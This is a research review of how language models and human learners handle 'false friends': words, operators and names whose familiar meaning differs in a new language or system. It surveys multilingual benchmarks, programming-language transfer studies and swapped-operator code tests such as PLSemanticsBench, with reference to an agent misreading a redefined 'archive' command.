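*Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced StingrayBench, an early test of how multilingual models handle false friends. Of its 705 items from four language pairs, 446 involve false friends, such as *pagi*, which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. In one task, the model is given a sentence in each language and chooses the more appropriate one, or answers that both are appropriate. In the other, it classifies a sentence's use of the word as correct or incorrect.

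The test has two scores, which separate favouring one language from plain guessing. If *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the model's accuracies in the two languages, then

bias = (arctan(*a*<sub>2</sub>/*a*<sub>1</sub>) − 45°) / 45°

comprehension = √(*a*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>²) / √2.

A bias of −1 means complete preference for the first language, and +1 for the second. A model that gets 90% right in Indonesian and 30% in Tagalog has a bias of −0.59 and a comprehension of 0.67. A model that guesses among three options scores about 33% in each language, which gives a bias of 0 but a comprehension of only 0.33.

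In the yes-or-no task, a model that had seen only the Indonesian meaning would be right about every Indonesian sentence and wrong about every Tagalog one, for a bias of −1 and a comprehension of 0.71. A model that knew both meanings but always chose the Indonesian one would get the same scores. StingrayBench therefore can't distinguish an agent that has never seen the local meaning from one that has seen it and ignored it.

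The 2024 models did well on words with the same meaning in both languages but performed close to chance on false friends. They also tended to favour the language with more training text. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) uses *Angel*, which means "fishing rod" in German, as an example of the problem.

Newer models still have trouble with false friends. Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026), in *When Similar Means Different*, collected 1,858 pairs of similar Arabic and Hebrew words, of which 858 share a meaning, 364 are false friends and the rest are loanwords. One pair of false friends is Arabic *lahm* ("meat") and Hebrew *lehem* ("bread"). In the labelling task, models classified each pair by type from the two words alone. In the sentence task, they were given an Arabic and a Hebrew sentence and had to label whether one or both made sense. For the false friends,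 a human translator had replaced the correct word in one sentence with the lookalike. Chance accuracy is about 33% in both tasks.

| Model | Labelling: same meaning | Labelling: false friends | Sentences: same meaning | Sentences: false friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 71.4% | 94.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 47.0% | 88.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3% | 47.8% | 91.5% | 50.8% |
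| Gemma-4-31B | 84.0% | 38.7% | 90.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.6% | 1.1% | 17.0% | 50.1% |

GPT-4o was much better than GPT-5.4 at labelling false friends but much worse at noticing when a sentence misused one. Recognising that a word has two meanings is evidently a different skill from applying the right one, so asking an agent whether "archive" has a special meaning in its system may be a poor test of whether it will use the command correctly.

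These scores can reflect a preference for one answer as well as misreading. "Both sentences make sense" is always correct for words with a shared meaning and always wrong for false friends, so a model that tends to give this answer will do well on the first group and badly on the second. The smaller Qwen3-8B fits this pattern, scoring 87.8% on words with a shared meaning and 6.3% on false friends. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below chance on the easier sentences, so it may have had trouble with the task itself.

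The labels are also open to dispute. Another language expert checked 149 of the pairs and disagreed with the first on 15% of them, nearly always about whether the two words shared a meaning. The sentence task also has no items where the out-of-place word lacks a lookalike, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the resemblance and how much from spotting odd sentences in general.

### When the wrong meaning is on offer

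In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) compared how five small open models handled the same kinds of word across several tasks. They paired English with French, German and Spanish. Their false friends were interlingual homographs, words spelled the same or nearly the same in two languages.

When asked whether two words meant the same thing, most of the models relied heavily on spelling. LLaMA-3 was right about 94.6% of the pairs with a shared meaning but only 24.9% of the homographs, where guessing would give 50%. It almost always said that identically spelled words had the same meaning, so it got none of the identical French and Spanish homographs right and only 2.9% of the German ones. When the spellings differed slightly, it got between 27% and 40% right. BLOOMZ got 90% of the homographs right,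 but only because it answered "different" to nearly everything.

A second task gave the model a word, its language and two definitions to choose from. The wrong definition was the word's meaning in the other language if the word was a homograph, and an unrelated meaning otherwise. Accuracy on homographs was often not much lower than on other words. LLaMA-3.1 chose correctly for 72.3% of Spanish homographs, 73.5% of Spanish words that share a meaning with English, and 74.3% of ordinary Spanish words. In French, accuracy on homographs was about seven percentage points lower than on the other two groups.

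Naming the language and spelling out both meanings may have helped the models keep the meanings apart. The models were also weak at the task in general, which limited how much interference could show. Whether a model classified two words as different in meaning barely predicted whether it could define them.

Tanwar and colleagues' sentence experiment is more relevant to agents, because the surrounding text favoured one meaning. They put a word from one language into a sentence where its lookalike from another language would fit better. For example, an English sentence about something floating into the sky contained Spanish *balón* ("ball") instead of "balloon". Linguists then worked out from LLaMA-3.1's answers which meaning it had used.

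When French, German and Spanish words appeared in English sentences, the model gave them the English meaning 60% to 69% of the time. It could have been following the sentence or favoring English. But when an English word appeared in a French, German or Spanish sentence that called for the non-English meaning, the model still used the English one 62% of the time. Context often did not override the meaning from the language the model probably knew best.

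Similarly, an agent that has only hints about a local meaning may keep to the ordinary one, even if the records around it suggest that "archive" deletes things. But the comparison is loose, because LLaMA-3.1 had learned both meanings in training, whereas the agent would have to infer one of them, which is harder. On the other hand, the experiment used one small model from 2024, and a mixed-language sentence has no obviously correct reading.

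The similarity of the two settings may also matter. In *False Friends or Cognates?*, Vázquez Abuín, Camacho-Collados and Garcia (2026) built six datasets for Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. Larger models had improved a great deal, while small ones still struggled. Models also tended to do worse on the more closely related languages. That result fits the prediction that distinctive context helps, but other differences between language pairs, such as the amount of text available for training, could also explain it.

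### Whether models find a shared form harder to learn

Researchers need to control a model's training to study how it learns. For *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 400 million words and word pieces, three quarters Dutch and the rest English. They varied how the models represented words that look the same in both languages, such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch.

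A language model stores an embedding for each item in its vocabulary, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Text in either language changes the embedding of *brand* if Dutch and English share one; otherwise, each language changes only its own. The researchers trained four models: one shared embeddings for all lookalikes, one only for lookalikes with the same meaning, one only for false friends, and one kept nearly all words separate.

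They then measured surprisal, which is high when the model does not expect a word:

surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> P(word | preceding text).

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. Each of 32 Dutch sentences came in two versions with the same opening, followed by either a false friend or a control word of similar length and frequency.

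False friends had lower surprisal than the controls in the two models that shared their embeddings across languages, and there was no reliable difference in the other two. If a conflicting English meaning made the words harder to process, their surprisal should have been higher. The likely reason it was lower is that a shared embedding is trained on text from both languages. Once the researchers accounted for the words' English frequency, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant.

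People do not show this advantage. In earlier studies, bilinguals read false friends more slowly than control words or at the same speed, and Dutch readers of these sentences showed no difference. Only the model that limited shared embeddings to words with the same meaning matched the human pattern. The researchers had specified which words those were, so the model does not explain how people keep the meanings apart.

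Kallini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about usefulness in *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025). According to Škrjanec and colleagues' summary, models answered questions and drew inferences better when their languages shared word forms than when they shared none, even if the shared forms were false friends.

Neither result means that a model will interpret a false friend correctly. Surprisal reflects the probability the model assigns to the word *brand*, not whether it interprets the word as "fire". These models also saw many examples of both uses during training, while an agent may see the new meaning of "archive" only once, in a manual. The findings are more relevant to a developer who trains a model further on a company's own documents. They suggest that familiar names need not make those documents harder to learn. However, such a model could accurately predict the word "archive"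 in the company's manuals and still mistakenly use the command to store a record.

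## Studies of people changing programming languages and interfaces

Programmers who learn a second language are in a similar position to an agent in the changed records system. Most of what they know still applies, but some familiar symbols now mean something else. In Python, for example, `==` tests whether two lists have the same contents, while in Java it tests whether two array variables refer to the same array in memory. Two separate Java arrays that each hold the numbers 1, 2 and 3 therefore compare as unequal, and the program runs without any warning.

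Of the research on humans, studies of people changing programming languages and interfaces come closest to the situation of an agent at work. But in many of them, people only read code and didn't write or run it, so the studies are better evidence of whether people know a new meaning than of whether they act on it.

### Three kinds of carryover

Ethel Tshukudu and Quintin Cutts developed a model of how beginners learn a second programming language. It assumes that beginners match new code to old code by its syntax, or written form, and carry the old meaning over automatically. Tshukudu (2022), in *Understanding conceptual transfer in students learning a new programming language*, sorts the building blocks of the two languages, called constructs, into three classes:

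| Class | Syntax | Meaning | Example in Python and Java | Predicted effect of earlier learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True carryover | Similar | Same | While loop | Helps |
| False carryover | Similar | Different | Two equals signs between arrays | Interferes |
| Abstract true carryover | Different | Same | Python dictionary and Java object | Little or none |

In the changed records system, "archive" is a false carryover, the second class. "Dorvex" belongs in the third class because deleting a record is a familiar operation and only its name is new. Comparing these two classes roughly shows how much harm a misleading name does.

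Tshukudu tested the model with quizzes in which students predicted what short programs would print. Each student answered matching questions in both languages, starting with the newer one. One group of 46 students who knew only Python guessed at Java before their first lesson. Another group of 70 took a different quiz after three weeks of Java. Their average scores were:

| Class | First group: Python | First group: Java, before lessons | Second group: Python | Second group: Java, after three weeks |
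|---|---|---|---|---|
| True carryover | 89% | 69% | 90% | 84% |
| False carryover | 80% | 5% | 85% | 32% |
| Abstract true carryover | 72% | 19% | 80% | 47% |

In Java, both groups did worst on the false carryovers, scoring about 15 percentage points lower than on the third class. A misleading form could lower scores by more than that, because a Java object differs from a Python dictionary in more than its name and is probably harder to learn than a renamed command.

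The wrong answers are better evidence of interference than the averages. After three weeks of lessons, 94% of the second group correctly answered the question about equal arrays in Python, but only 11% did in Java. Tshukudu reports that 77% gave a Java answer that corresponded to their Python one, so most of the mistakes were intrusion errors. Integer division caused less trouble. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3.5 in Python but 3 in Java, because Java drops the fraction. On a question about this, 73% were right in Python and 54% in Java.

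### How much comes from the old language

Students can also get Java wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with Python. Tshukudu gave a similar quiz to 33 postgraduates who had learned Java first and were six weeks into Python. On some false carryovers they did much worse in Python, as the model predicts. On a *for* loop, for example, they scored 91% in Java and 15% in Python. But on equal arrays they scored only 33% in Java and 67% in Python.

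Tshukudu suggests that the newer language may have disrupted a weak grasp of the older one, which would be retroactive interference. A simpler possible explanation is that people expect equals signs to compare contents, whichever language they learn first. Tshukudu similarly suggests that students may be applying ordinary arithmetic to integer division. The source of the prior meaning would matter little for an agent, but these results make it risky to blame every such error on the first language.

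The standard test for negative transfer requires learners without the earlier learning, and a later study happened to include a few. In *Knowledge Transfer and False Friends*, Du, Schantong and Siegmund gave a Java quiz to 84 students in the first week of a course that most of them entered knowing C. One question compared two separate pieces of text with the same contents. About 5% of the students who knew only C answered it correctly, and none of the handful with little experience in any language did. The second group was far too small to settle the matter, but the results give no sign that knowing C made this question harder.

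The same study found that students often failed where the model predicts success. In both C and Java, a variable created in a loop can't be used outside it, yet just 16% of the students who knew only C correctly answered a question about this. Du and colleagues conclude that results depended more on the particular concept than on the class it belonged to. So the model is useful for identifying where a familiar form may mislead people, but less reliable for predicting how many will make mistakes.

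### Teaching the differences

Contrast teaching puts the old and new meanings side by side and explains how they differ. Tshukudu tried it in an experiment at the University of Oslo with 97 students who knew Python and were starting Java. One randomly assigned group spent 40 minutes in pairs, matching pieces of Java to their Python equivalents and explaining what was the same and what differed. They could look things up or run the code. The others solved ordinary programming problems in Java.

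Both groups averaged 1.40 out of 5 on false carryovers beforehand. Afterwards the contrast group averaged 3.1 and the other group 1.53. The difference was largest for integer division, which 96% of the contrast group and 19% of the others got right. In the contrast group, 49% knew what Java does when a program adds a number to a piece of text, against 2% of the others. Contrast did not help with equal arrays, where the contrast group scored 75% and the others 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

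The test came straight after the lesson and used the same kind of code-reading task that the contrast group had just practised, which may have exaggerated the benefit. A longer trial in Glasgow suggests that the benefit can last beyond one session. A lecturer had students guess at Java in the first lesson, showed them where their knowledge of Python had misled them, and compared the two languages throughout the next two weeks. In the third week, these 32 students averaged 2.75 out of 4 on false carryovers. The previous year's group of 30, taught by the same lecturer without the comparisons, averaged 1.1. On equal arrays, the scores were 66% and 13%. The evidence is weaker than in Oslo because the groups came from different years and only the later one studied online.

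The Glasgow lecturer learned only from an earlier quiz that students held these misconceptions, and then struggled to explain the contrasts because of a limited knowledge of Python. Anyone who writes a contrast has to know both meanings, which should be easy for a word like "archive" but harder for a company term whose local meaning differs only slightly from the usual one.

Ordinary teaching may help students less with false friends than with material that looks new. A year after their first test, Du and colleagues quizzed 50 new students who had already taken a general Java tutorial. On a question about classes, a feature that C lacks, 71% answered correctly, up from 39% the year before. Scores on three false friends were only 10 to 17 points higher. The comparison is only suggestive, because the students were different and the researchers had revised some questions.

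*It's Like Python But* (Shrestha, Barik and Parnin, 2018) presents Transfer Tutor, a program that teaches R to people who know Python by contrasting the two languages. It shows one line of code in each language and lets the learner step through the parts. Some notes cover what carries over, others introduce new facts, and those labelled "gotchas" cover code that looks familiar but fails or behaves differently in R. For example, double square brackets can select several columns of a table in Python but only one in R.

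Twenty graduate students took the same seven-question test before and after using a tool that taught R through contrasts with another language, and all of them improved. On two questions, including how to select the first row of a table, nobody answered correctly before and all twenty did after. On a question about selecting a column, the number of correct answers rose only from none to one. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the contrasts taught people more than a plain R lesson would have. Some participants were reluctant to accept the explanations without running the code, a sensible habit that an agent could copy when a trial run is safe.

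### The case against common negative transfer

Singley and Anderson doubted that negative transfer is common in practised skills. They taught people several computer text editors, including one with rearranged commands. In their theory, a skill consists of many small rules of the form "in this situation, do that", and experience with one task helps with another to the extent that they share rules. An editor with rearranged commands still requires the user to find the right line and decide what to change. Only the rules for particular keys need replacing, so people who already know another editor should do better than beginners overall. *Negative Transfer in the Learning of Typing Tasks* (Kershaw, 2006) reports that Singley and Anderson found people performed better than their baseline after two days of practice.

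The theory's predictions depend on correctly listing the rules that two tasks share. According to the National Academies chapter on transfer, it is circular to observe transfer first and then infer which elements the tasks had in common. Transfer between two tasks can also be much lower or higher than their apparent similarity suggests.

Anderson (1995), in *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages*, reports further evidence that old skills interfere little with new ones. In one experiment, students who had practised one way of writing a loop in Pascal did not suffer when a problem called for another. In others, people who had learned one of the languages LISP, Prolog and Pascal wrote code in a second no faster and with no fewer errors than beginners, though they did read explanations faster when the two languages shared the ideas being explained. But the three languages look quite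 different, so they contain fewer false friends than Python and Java do, which makes these experiments a weak test of whether familiar forms mislead.

Anderson also found that when programmers who knew two languages solved a problem in one and then in the other, they spent less time planning the second solution. But they tended to reuse the method that suited the first language, even when a different one suited the second. Measuring only planning time would miss this drawback.

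### Errors that skilled people miss

Woltz, Gardner and Bell replied to Singley and Anderson in 2000, arguing that practice can produce "strong-but-wrong" responses, in which a person continues a well-learned sequence in a situation that only partly matches it. *Errors in Skilled Performance*, an earlier report by Woltz on work with Gardner, describes experiments that show how this might happen.

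In the main task, people reduced a four-digit number to one digit, working from left to right and carrying each result forward. There were four rules:

- Two identical digits become that digit.
- Two digits that differ by two become the digit between them.
- Two consecutive digits become the next digit in the same direction.
- Any other pair becomes its second digit.

In the problem 4469, the two 4s become 4, then 4 and 6 become 5, and finally 5 and 9 become 9. In 4466 the first two steps are the same, but the last pair is 5 and 6, which become 7. Someone who has solved hundreds of problems like 4469 may apply its last rule out of habit and answer 6.

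Seventy-two students practised 12 of the 24 possible orders of rules. About half of the students solved 1,320 problems and the rest solved 360. Then everyone was given problems with a mixture of practised and new orders. They could press the space bar to retake any problem they thought they had got wrong. The researchers counted an error as undetected if the student did not retake the problem.

The more practised group was faster overall, but made undetected errors on about 10% of problems with a new order, compared with 4% to 6% in every other condition. The practised group made these errors as quickly as it gave correct answers, whereas the other group was much slower when it made them. This supports the idea that the skilled students were following an old routine instead of working out an answer.

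A simpler version of the task gives more direct evidence of negative transfer. Air Force recruits made errors on 10% of problems when the whole task was new to them. After practising some rule orders, they made errors on 20% of problems with new orders. In a follow-up that varied the number of practice problems, recruits who had practised more made more errors on new orders. This agrees with the prediction that stronger prior learning interferes more, which earlier experiments had left in doubt.

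Another experiment complicates the explanation. It compared new orders that began like a practised one with new orders that began differently. People made about the same number of undetected errors on both, so partial resemblance did not make errors more common. But they solved the partly familiar problems about a quarter of a second faster, and their undetected errors on those problems were also quick. The old routine thus saved time on most problems but produced fast mistakes on some.

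It is less clear why some people are more prone to such errors. Gardner, Gyll and Woltz (2000) found correlations suggesting that the main cause is difficulty turning attention away from expected or familiar operations, and that people who make these errors in one skill tend to make them in others. These correlations do not establish the cause, and an AI agent may not have the same weakness.

### Switched keys and changed controls

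Typing is a well-learned skill with immediate feedback, since a wrong letter appears on the screen. Kershaw had 102 students type on an ordinary keyboard for a day, then for the next three days on one that swapped *r* with *o* and *f* with *y*. This is the A-Br design, because it pairs the same keys and letters in new ways.

On the first day with the switched keys, students took about a second longer than before to type one of the four letters correctly. On the third day they were still about 0.4 seconds slower, so the effect lasted longer than Singley and Anderson's results suggest. Skilled typists were no slower on these letters than poor typists, but they more often hit the letter's old key. This agrees with Woltz and Gardner's experiment. However, Kershaw had no group learning entirely new keys, and so could not separate interference from the work of learning any new layout. For people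 who alternate between two keyboards, the new one may also disrupt their use of the old one.

A typing error is easy to see and correct, but a wrong movement on an industrial control panel may not be. Kershaw cites Besnard and Cacitti's 2005 study of accidents caused by interface changes as part of the evidence that people can fail to notice a change and make fast errors. Other studies, including Singley and Anderson's, suggest that people notice the change and slow down. Slowing down adds a little time to every action, while someone who doesn't notice the change loses no time until an old response causes harm.

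### How small losses and severe errors go together

The two sides of this dispute may both be right, because an average over a whole task can hide what happens on its few changed parts. Let *q* be the share of actions whose meaning has changed. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which experience raises the success rate on unchanged actions, and *l* the number by which it lowers the rate on changed ones. Then

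net effect = (1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of commands have changed. Newcomers succeed on 80% of both changed and unchanged commands. Experienced users succeed on 98% of the unchanged commands but only 40% of the changed ones. Experience therefore raises the overall success rate by about 15 percentage points (0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 40). By the standard measure this is strong positive transfer, even though experienced users fail on 60% of the changed commands and newcomers fail on only 20%.

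The result reverses if errors on the changed commands are serious enough, as when "archive" deletes four hundred accounts. If an ordinary error takes one minute to fix and an error on a changed command takes 500, newcomers lose an average of 5.2 minutes per command and experienced users lose 15.

Whether a person notices a mistake matters as much as the harm it does. A programmer who assigns text to a variable meant for whole numbers in Java gets an error message before the program runs, but one who compares two arrays with == gets only a wrong result. A mistake with the changed "archive" command is similarly hard to notice, because the accounts leave the active list just as the agent expects. An experiment on agents should therefore score the changed commands separately and record which errors the agent caught in time to undo.

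## Experiments that change what code symbols mean

Code allows unusually clean tests of interference because an experimenter can redefine the plus sign in one line, or replace it with a symbol that has no earlier meaning, and then calculate the correct answer exactly.

In 2023, Miceli-Barone and colleagues began Python programs with a line that swapped the built-in functions `len` and `print`, so that `len` printed text instead of measuring length. Models of the time tended to continue the programs as if the functions had not been swapped, and some larger models were more confident in the wrong version than smaller ones. Later experiments have added unfamiliar symbols for comparison, much as "dorvex" is compared with "archive".

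In all of these experiments, models predict or write code without running it, so they cannot check the result as an agent could.

### One program under three sets of rules

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLSemanticsBench, a test that uses a simplified version of the programming language C. Each prompt gives a model the complete formal rules of the language, one short worked example and a program, and tells it to use only those rules. The model must work out the final value of every variable, and its answer counts as correct only if all the values are right.

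There are three conditions. In the first, every symbol has its standard meaning. In the second, pairs of familiar operators swap meanings: plus with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". In the third, letters from Caucasian Albanian, a rarely seen script, replace the familiar operators and keywords, and only the rules define what the letters mean.

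Here is a three-line program, without the lines that declare its variables:

```
x = 8;
y = (x + 2);
z = (y * 3);
```

With unfamiliar symbols, it might read `x € 8; y € (x ★ 2); z € (y $ 3);`. These symbols come from a follow-up experiment by Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. Worked by hand, the three conditions give:

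| Condition | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Swapped | 8 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| Unfamiliar | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 10 × 3 = 30 |

A model that kept the ordinary meanings under the swap would answer 30 for z instead of the correct 2. If it applied only the new meaning of the plus sign, it would get 18. If it applied only the new meaning of the multiplication sign, it would get 3, because this language drops fractions. Wrong answers could therefore show which symbols a model misread, but Thimmaiah and colleagues did not sort them by symbol.

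### How much the swap costs

The benchmark has two formats for the same rules, a K format with 36 fairly broad rules and a small-step format with 78 finer ones. Addition takes one K rule but three small-step rules: one to work out the left side, one to work out the right side and one to add the results.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 162 programs with a median length of 19 lines, adapted from human solutions to coding problems. All the models except Llama 3.3 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 to explain its reasoning step by step.

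| Model | K: standard | K: swapped | K: unfamiliar | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |

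The unfamiliar symbols help show how much of the loss comes from changing the meanings of familiar ones. Under the K rules, o3-mini lost 16 percentage points with unfamiliar symbols and another 43 with familiar symbols whose meanings had changed. Llama 3.3 lost 19 points and then another 53. These results strongly support the first prediction of interference theory, that misleading names cause more mistakes than neutral ones.

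Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It did three points better with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones under the K rules, a difference of about five programs, and two points worse under the small-step rules. A strong prior meaning need not cause much interference if the model is capable enough, at least on short programs.

The two changed conditions are not perfectly matched. The programs with unfamiliar symbols do the same calculations as the originals, but Thimmaiah and colleagues describe the swapped programs as having the same text as the standard ones, so they compute something different. For example, a loop that should continue while a counter is at most 8 now continues while it is at least 8, and may stop immediately. However, Gemini's results of 97% and 98% show that the swapped programs are not too hard to work out from the rules.

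### Reading a rule and applying it

To check whether models fail because they can't read formal rules, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave them two multiple-choice tests, each with 200 questions per condition. In one, the model read a description in ordinary English and chose the matching rule from five. In the other, it read a rule and chose the matching description. The wrong options were as close as possible to the right one. For example, if the right answer was the rule for adding two numbers, a wrong option might be the rule for first working out the number on the left.

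Most models scored close to 100%, including under the swap, but Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored only about 80% to 90% when choosing small-step rules from descriptions. For most models, this rules out misunderstood notation as the explanation, but it does not show that they could keep using a rule while running a whole program. A model may correctly choose "plus subtracts" from a list and still add 8 and 2 when it runs the program. Similarly, GPT-4o was good at labelling Arabic and Hebrew false friends but poor at noticing when a sentence misused one.

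The researchers also checked whether the unfamiliar symbols had made the neutral condition unfairly hard by lengthening the text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and they may split a rare letter into several. The median short program took 142 tokens with the unfamiliar letters and 81 with ordinary symbols. When the researchers retested GPT-4o-mini with unfamiliar symbols that each took one token, its accuracy under the K rules fell from 8.2% to 6.2%, so the longer text did not seem to be the problem. But GPT-4o-mini was already failing nearly every program, so this result is weak evidence of how the stronger models would have done.

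Asking models to work step by step barely helped on swapped symbols. With the K rules, it raised Llama 3.3's accuracy from 29% to 75% on standard symbols and from 12% to 56% on unfamiliar ones, but accuracy on swapped symbols fell from 4% to 3%. Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini also got slightly worse on swapped symbols, and Qwen2.5 32B rose only from 4% to 8%. With the small-step rules, all four models got slightly worse.

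A likely reason is that writing out the steps helps a model keep track of its calculations but does not make it use the right operator. If it reads the plus sign as addition, it will get the wrong answer even if it works carefully. Training a model to reason at length does not reliably solve this either. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B, scored 88% with standard symbols, 58% with unfamiliar ones and 2% with swapped ones.

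The format of the rules greatly affected some models' scores. Under the swap, QwQ 32B scored 71% with K rules and 7% with small-step rules. It could use small-step rules when they defined unfamiliar symbols, scoring 86%, and failed only when they gave familiar symbols new meanings.

o3-mini did better with the small-step rules (63%, against 41% with the broader rules), and GPT-5-mini scored 79% with both, so broader rules don't always make a new meaning easier to use. This suggests that an agent's error rate could differ greatly between two manuals with the same content, and that which manual works better could depend on the model.

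### Longer programs

The benchmark also has two sets of 165 longer programs. A language model translated the medium set from competition solutions, and a program generator produced the long set at random. The researchers tested only the three models that had done best on the short programs on these sets. The table gives accuracy under the K rules, in the order standard, swapped, unfamiliar.

| Model | Short (median 19 lines) | Medium (106 lines) | Long (794 lines) |
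|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99, 79, 94 | 96, 76, 86 | 51, 14, 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100, 97, 94 | 94, 85, 91 | 69, 26, 49 |
| QwQ 32B | 98, 71, 82 | 83, 31, 61 | 16, 0, 3 |

Gemini departs from the first prediction only on short programs, where it scores three points higher with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones. With swapped symbols, it scores six points lower on medium programs and 23 points lower on long ones. With small-step rules, it scores 39% on long programs with swapped symbols and 47% with unfamiliar ones.

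For GPT-5-mini, by contrast, the gap between swapped and unfamiliar symbols shrinks from 15 points on short programs to 9 on long ones. Its total loss under the swap grows from 20 points to 37, but most of the extra loss also occurs with unfamiliar symbols. The 9-point gap is still large relative to the 23% it scores on long programs with unfamiliar symbols. QwQ's gap widens from 11 points on short programs to 30 on medium ones. It fails almost everything on long programs, so little can be learned about interference from its scores there.

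Part of the effect of length is probably that small risks add up. If a model reads each swapped operator correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that it reads *n* of them correctly is

P(all correct) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.99, the chance of getting every operator right is 90% for 10 operators and 37% for 100. Similarly, an agent that rarely misreads "archive" could still do so at least once over a long job.

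But the number of steps is only part of the explanation. The medium and long programs take about the same number of steps to run, with medians of 180 and 190, yet all three models do much worse on the long ones, even with standard symbols. The long programs contain far more code, with deeply nested loops and conditions, and the model has to find the parts that run. They also look quite unlike programs that people write, so scores on them may exaggerate the difficulty of long tasks in ordinary code.

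### Choosing the rules without doing the sums

Another task removes most of the need to keep track of changing values. The model receives a short piece of code and the variables' current values, and lists in order the numbers of the rules needed to run it. Under the K rules, the four best models scored:

| Model | Standard | Swapped | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 90 |
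| o3-mini | 93 | 65 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92 | 83 | 82 |
| QwQ 32B | 92 | 85 | 76 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues take the drops in performance under the swap as evidence that models still rely on the symbols' old meanings. The o3-mini results fit that explanation, but the other three models did at least as well with swapped symbols as with unfamiliar ones. Their difficulty seems to come from working with any unusual rules.

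The task may explain the difference. A model can find the rule for a plus sign by searching for the symbol and copying the rule's number, without determining whether the rule adds or subtracts. Asking an agent to cite the relevant rule before it acts would therefore be a weak safeguard.

In the hardest task, a model must give every rule and every intermediate value from the start of a program to its end. Only four models got any programs completely right. With small-step rules, Gemini scored 32% on standard symbols and 35% in both of the other conditions. The other models succeeded too rarely for their scores to measure interference clearly.

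### Newer models and untested predictions

All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of 2026 appear to have no published results on PLSemanticsBench. GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score on Wu and Xiao's redefined words suggests that current models would do much better on the short programs. It is weaker evidence about the long programs, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also nearly perfect on short ones.

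In a follow-up published in October 2026, Marinov and colleagues tested open-source models on a simpler question. The models had to say whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error and, if it would stop, which rule it broke. They still did especially badly with swapped and unfamiliar symbols, and they got worse as programs became more complex. The problem can therefore appear even when the answer is short.

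However, this is a less direct test of interference, because only one of the five kinds of error the researchers introduced, division by zero, involves an operator whose meaning the swap changes. The others are taking a remainder after division by zero, using a variable before declaring it, and placing either of two loop commands outside a loop. Changed comparisons can still determine which parts of a program run, and so whether it reaches an error.

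Neither experiment tests the second prediction, that swaps among familiar terms cause the most mistakes. The swap re-pairs old symbols with old meanings, as in the A-Br design from the word-list experiments. To find out whether this causes more mistakes than the A-C design, researchers would also need a condition that gives the plus sign a meaning no familiar symbol had before.

The swap may even be easier than most, because a model could replace each operator with its partner and then run the program as usual. Wickens and Cermak's list of opposites was also easier than most for people.

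The experiment does not test the third or fifth prediction either. All the swapped symbols are very familiar, so it cannot show whether stronger prior meanings interfere more, and it does not vary how closely the setting resembles ordinary programming. The fourth prediction, that errors will follow the old meaning, would explain why careful working fails under the swap, but confirming it would require checking how many of the wrong answers fit that meaning.

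### Names that misdescribe the code

A misleading function or variable name does not change what the program does. If a function called `compute_max` adds up a list of numbers, a model can still find the right answer by reading the function's code. Such a name tests whether the model can ignore a false hint, whereas a swapped operator requires it to replace an old meaning with a new one.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to predict the output of Python programs whose functions and variables had their original names, neutral placeholders such as `var1`, or misleading names. They used 37 complex programs from ClassEval, which contains larger pieces of code with descriptive names, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to competition problems, where names are often one or two letters long. The table gives average accuracy over five attempts,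 in the order original, placeholder, misleading.

| Model | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6, 70.2, 71.1 | 82.9, 75.5, 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6, 86.4, 83.7 | 99.3, 94.5, 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0, 85.5, 88.8 | 99.3, 98.6, 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1, 83.4, 80.8 | 80.2, 65.3, 75.5 |

Models usually did worse after any renaming, but accuracy was lower with misleading names than with placeholders in only four of the eight comparisons. On average, it was 1.7 points higher with misleading names. These results do not support the first prediction, though the samples are small. Someone who compared only the original and misleading names would have found a loss in all eight cases and might have attributed it to the false meanings.

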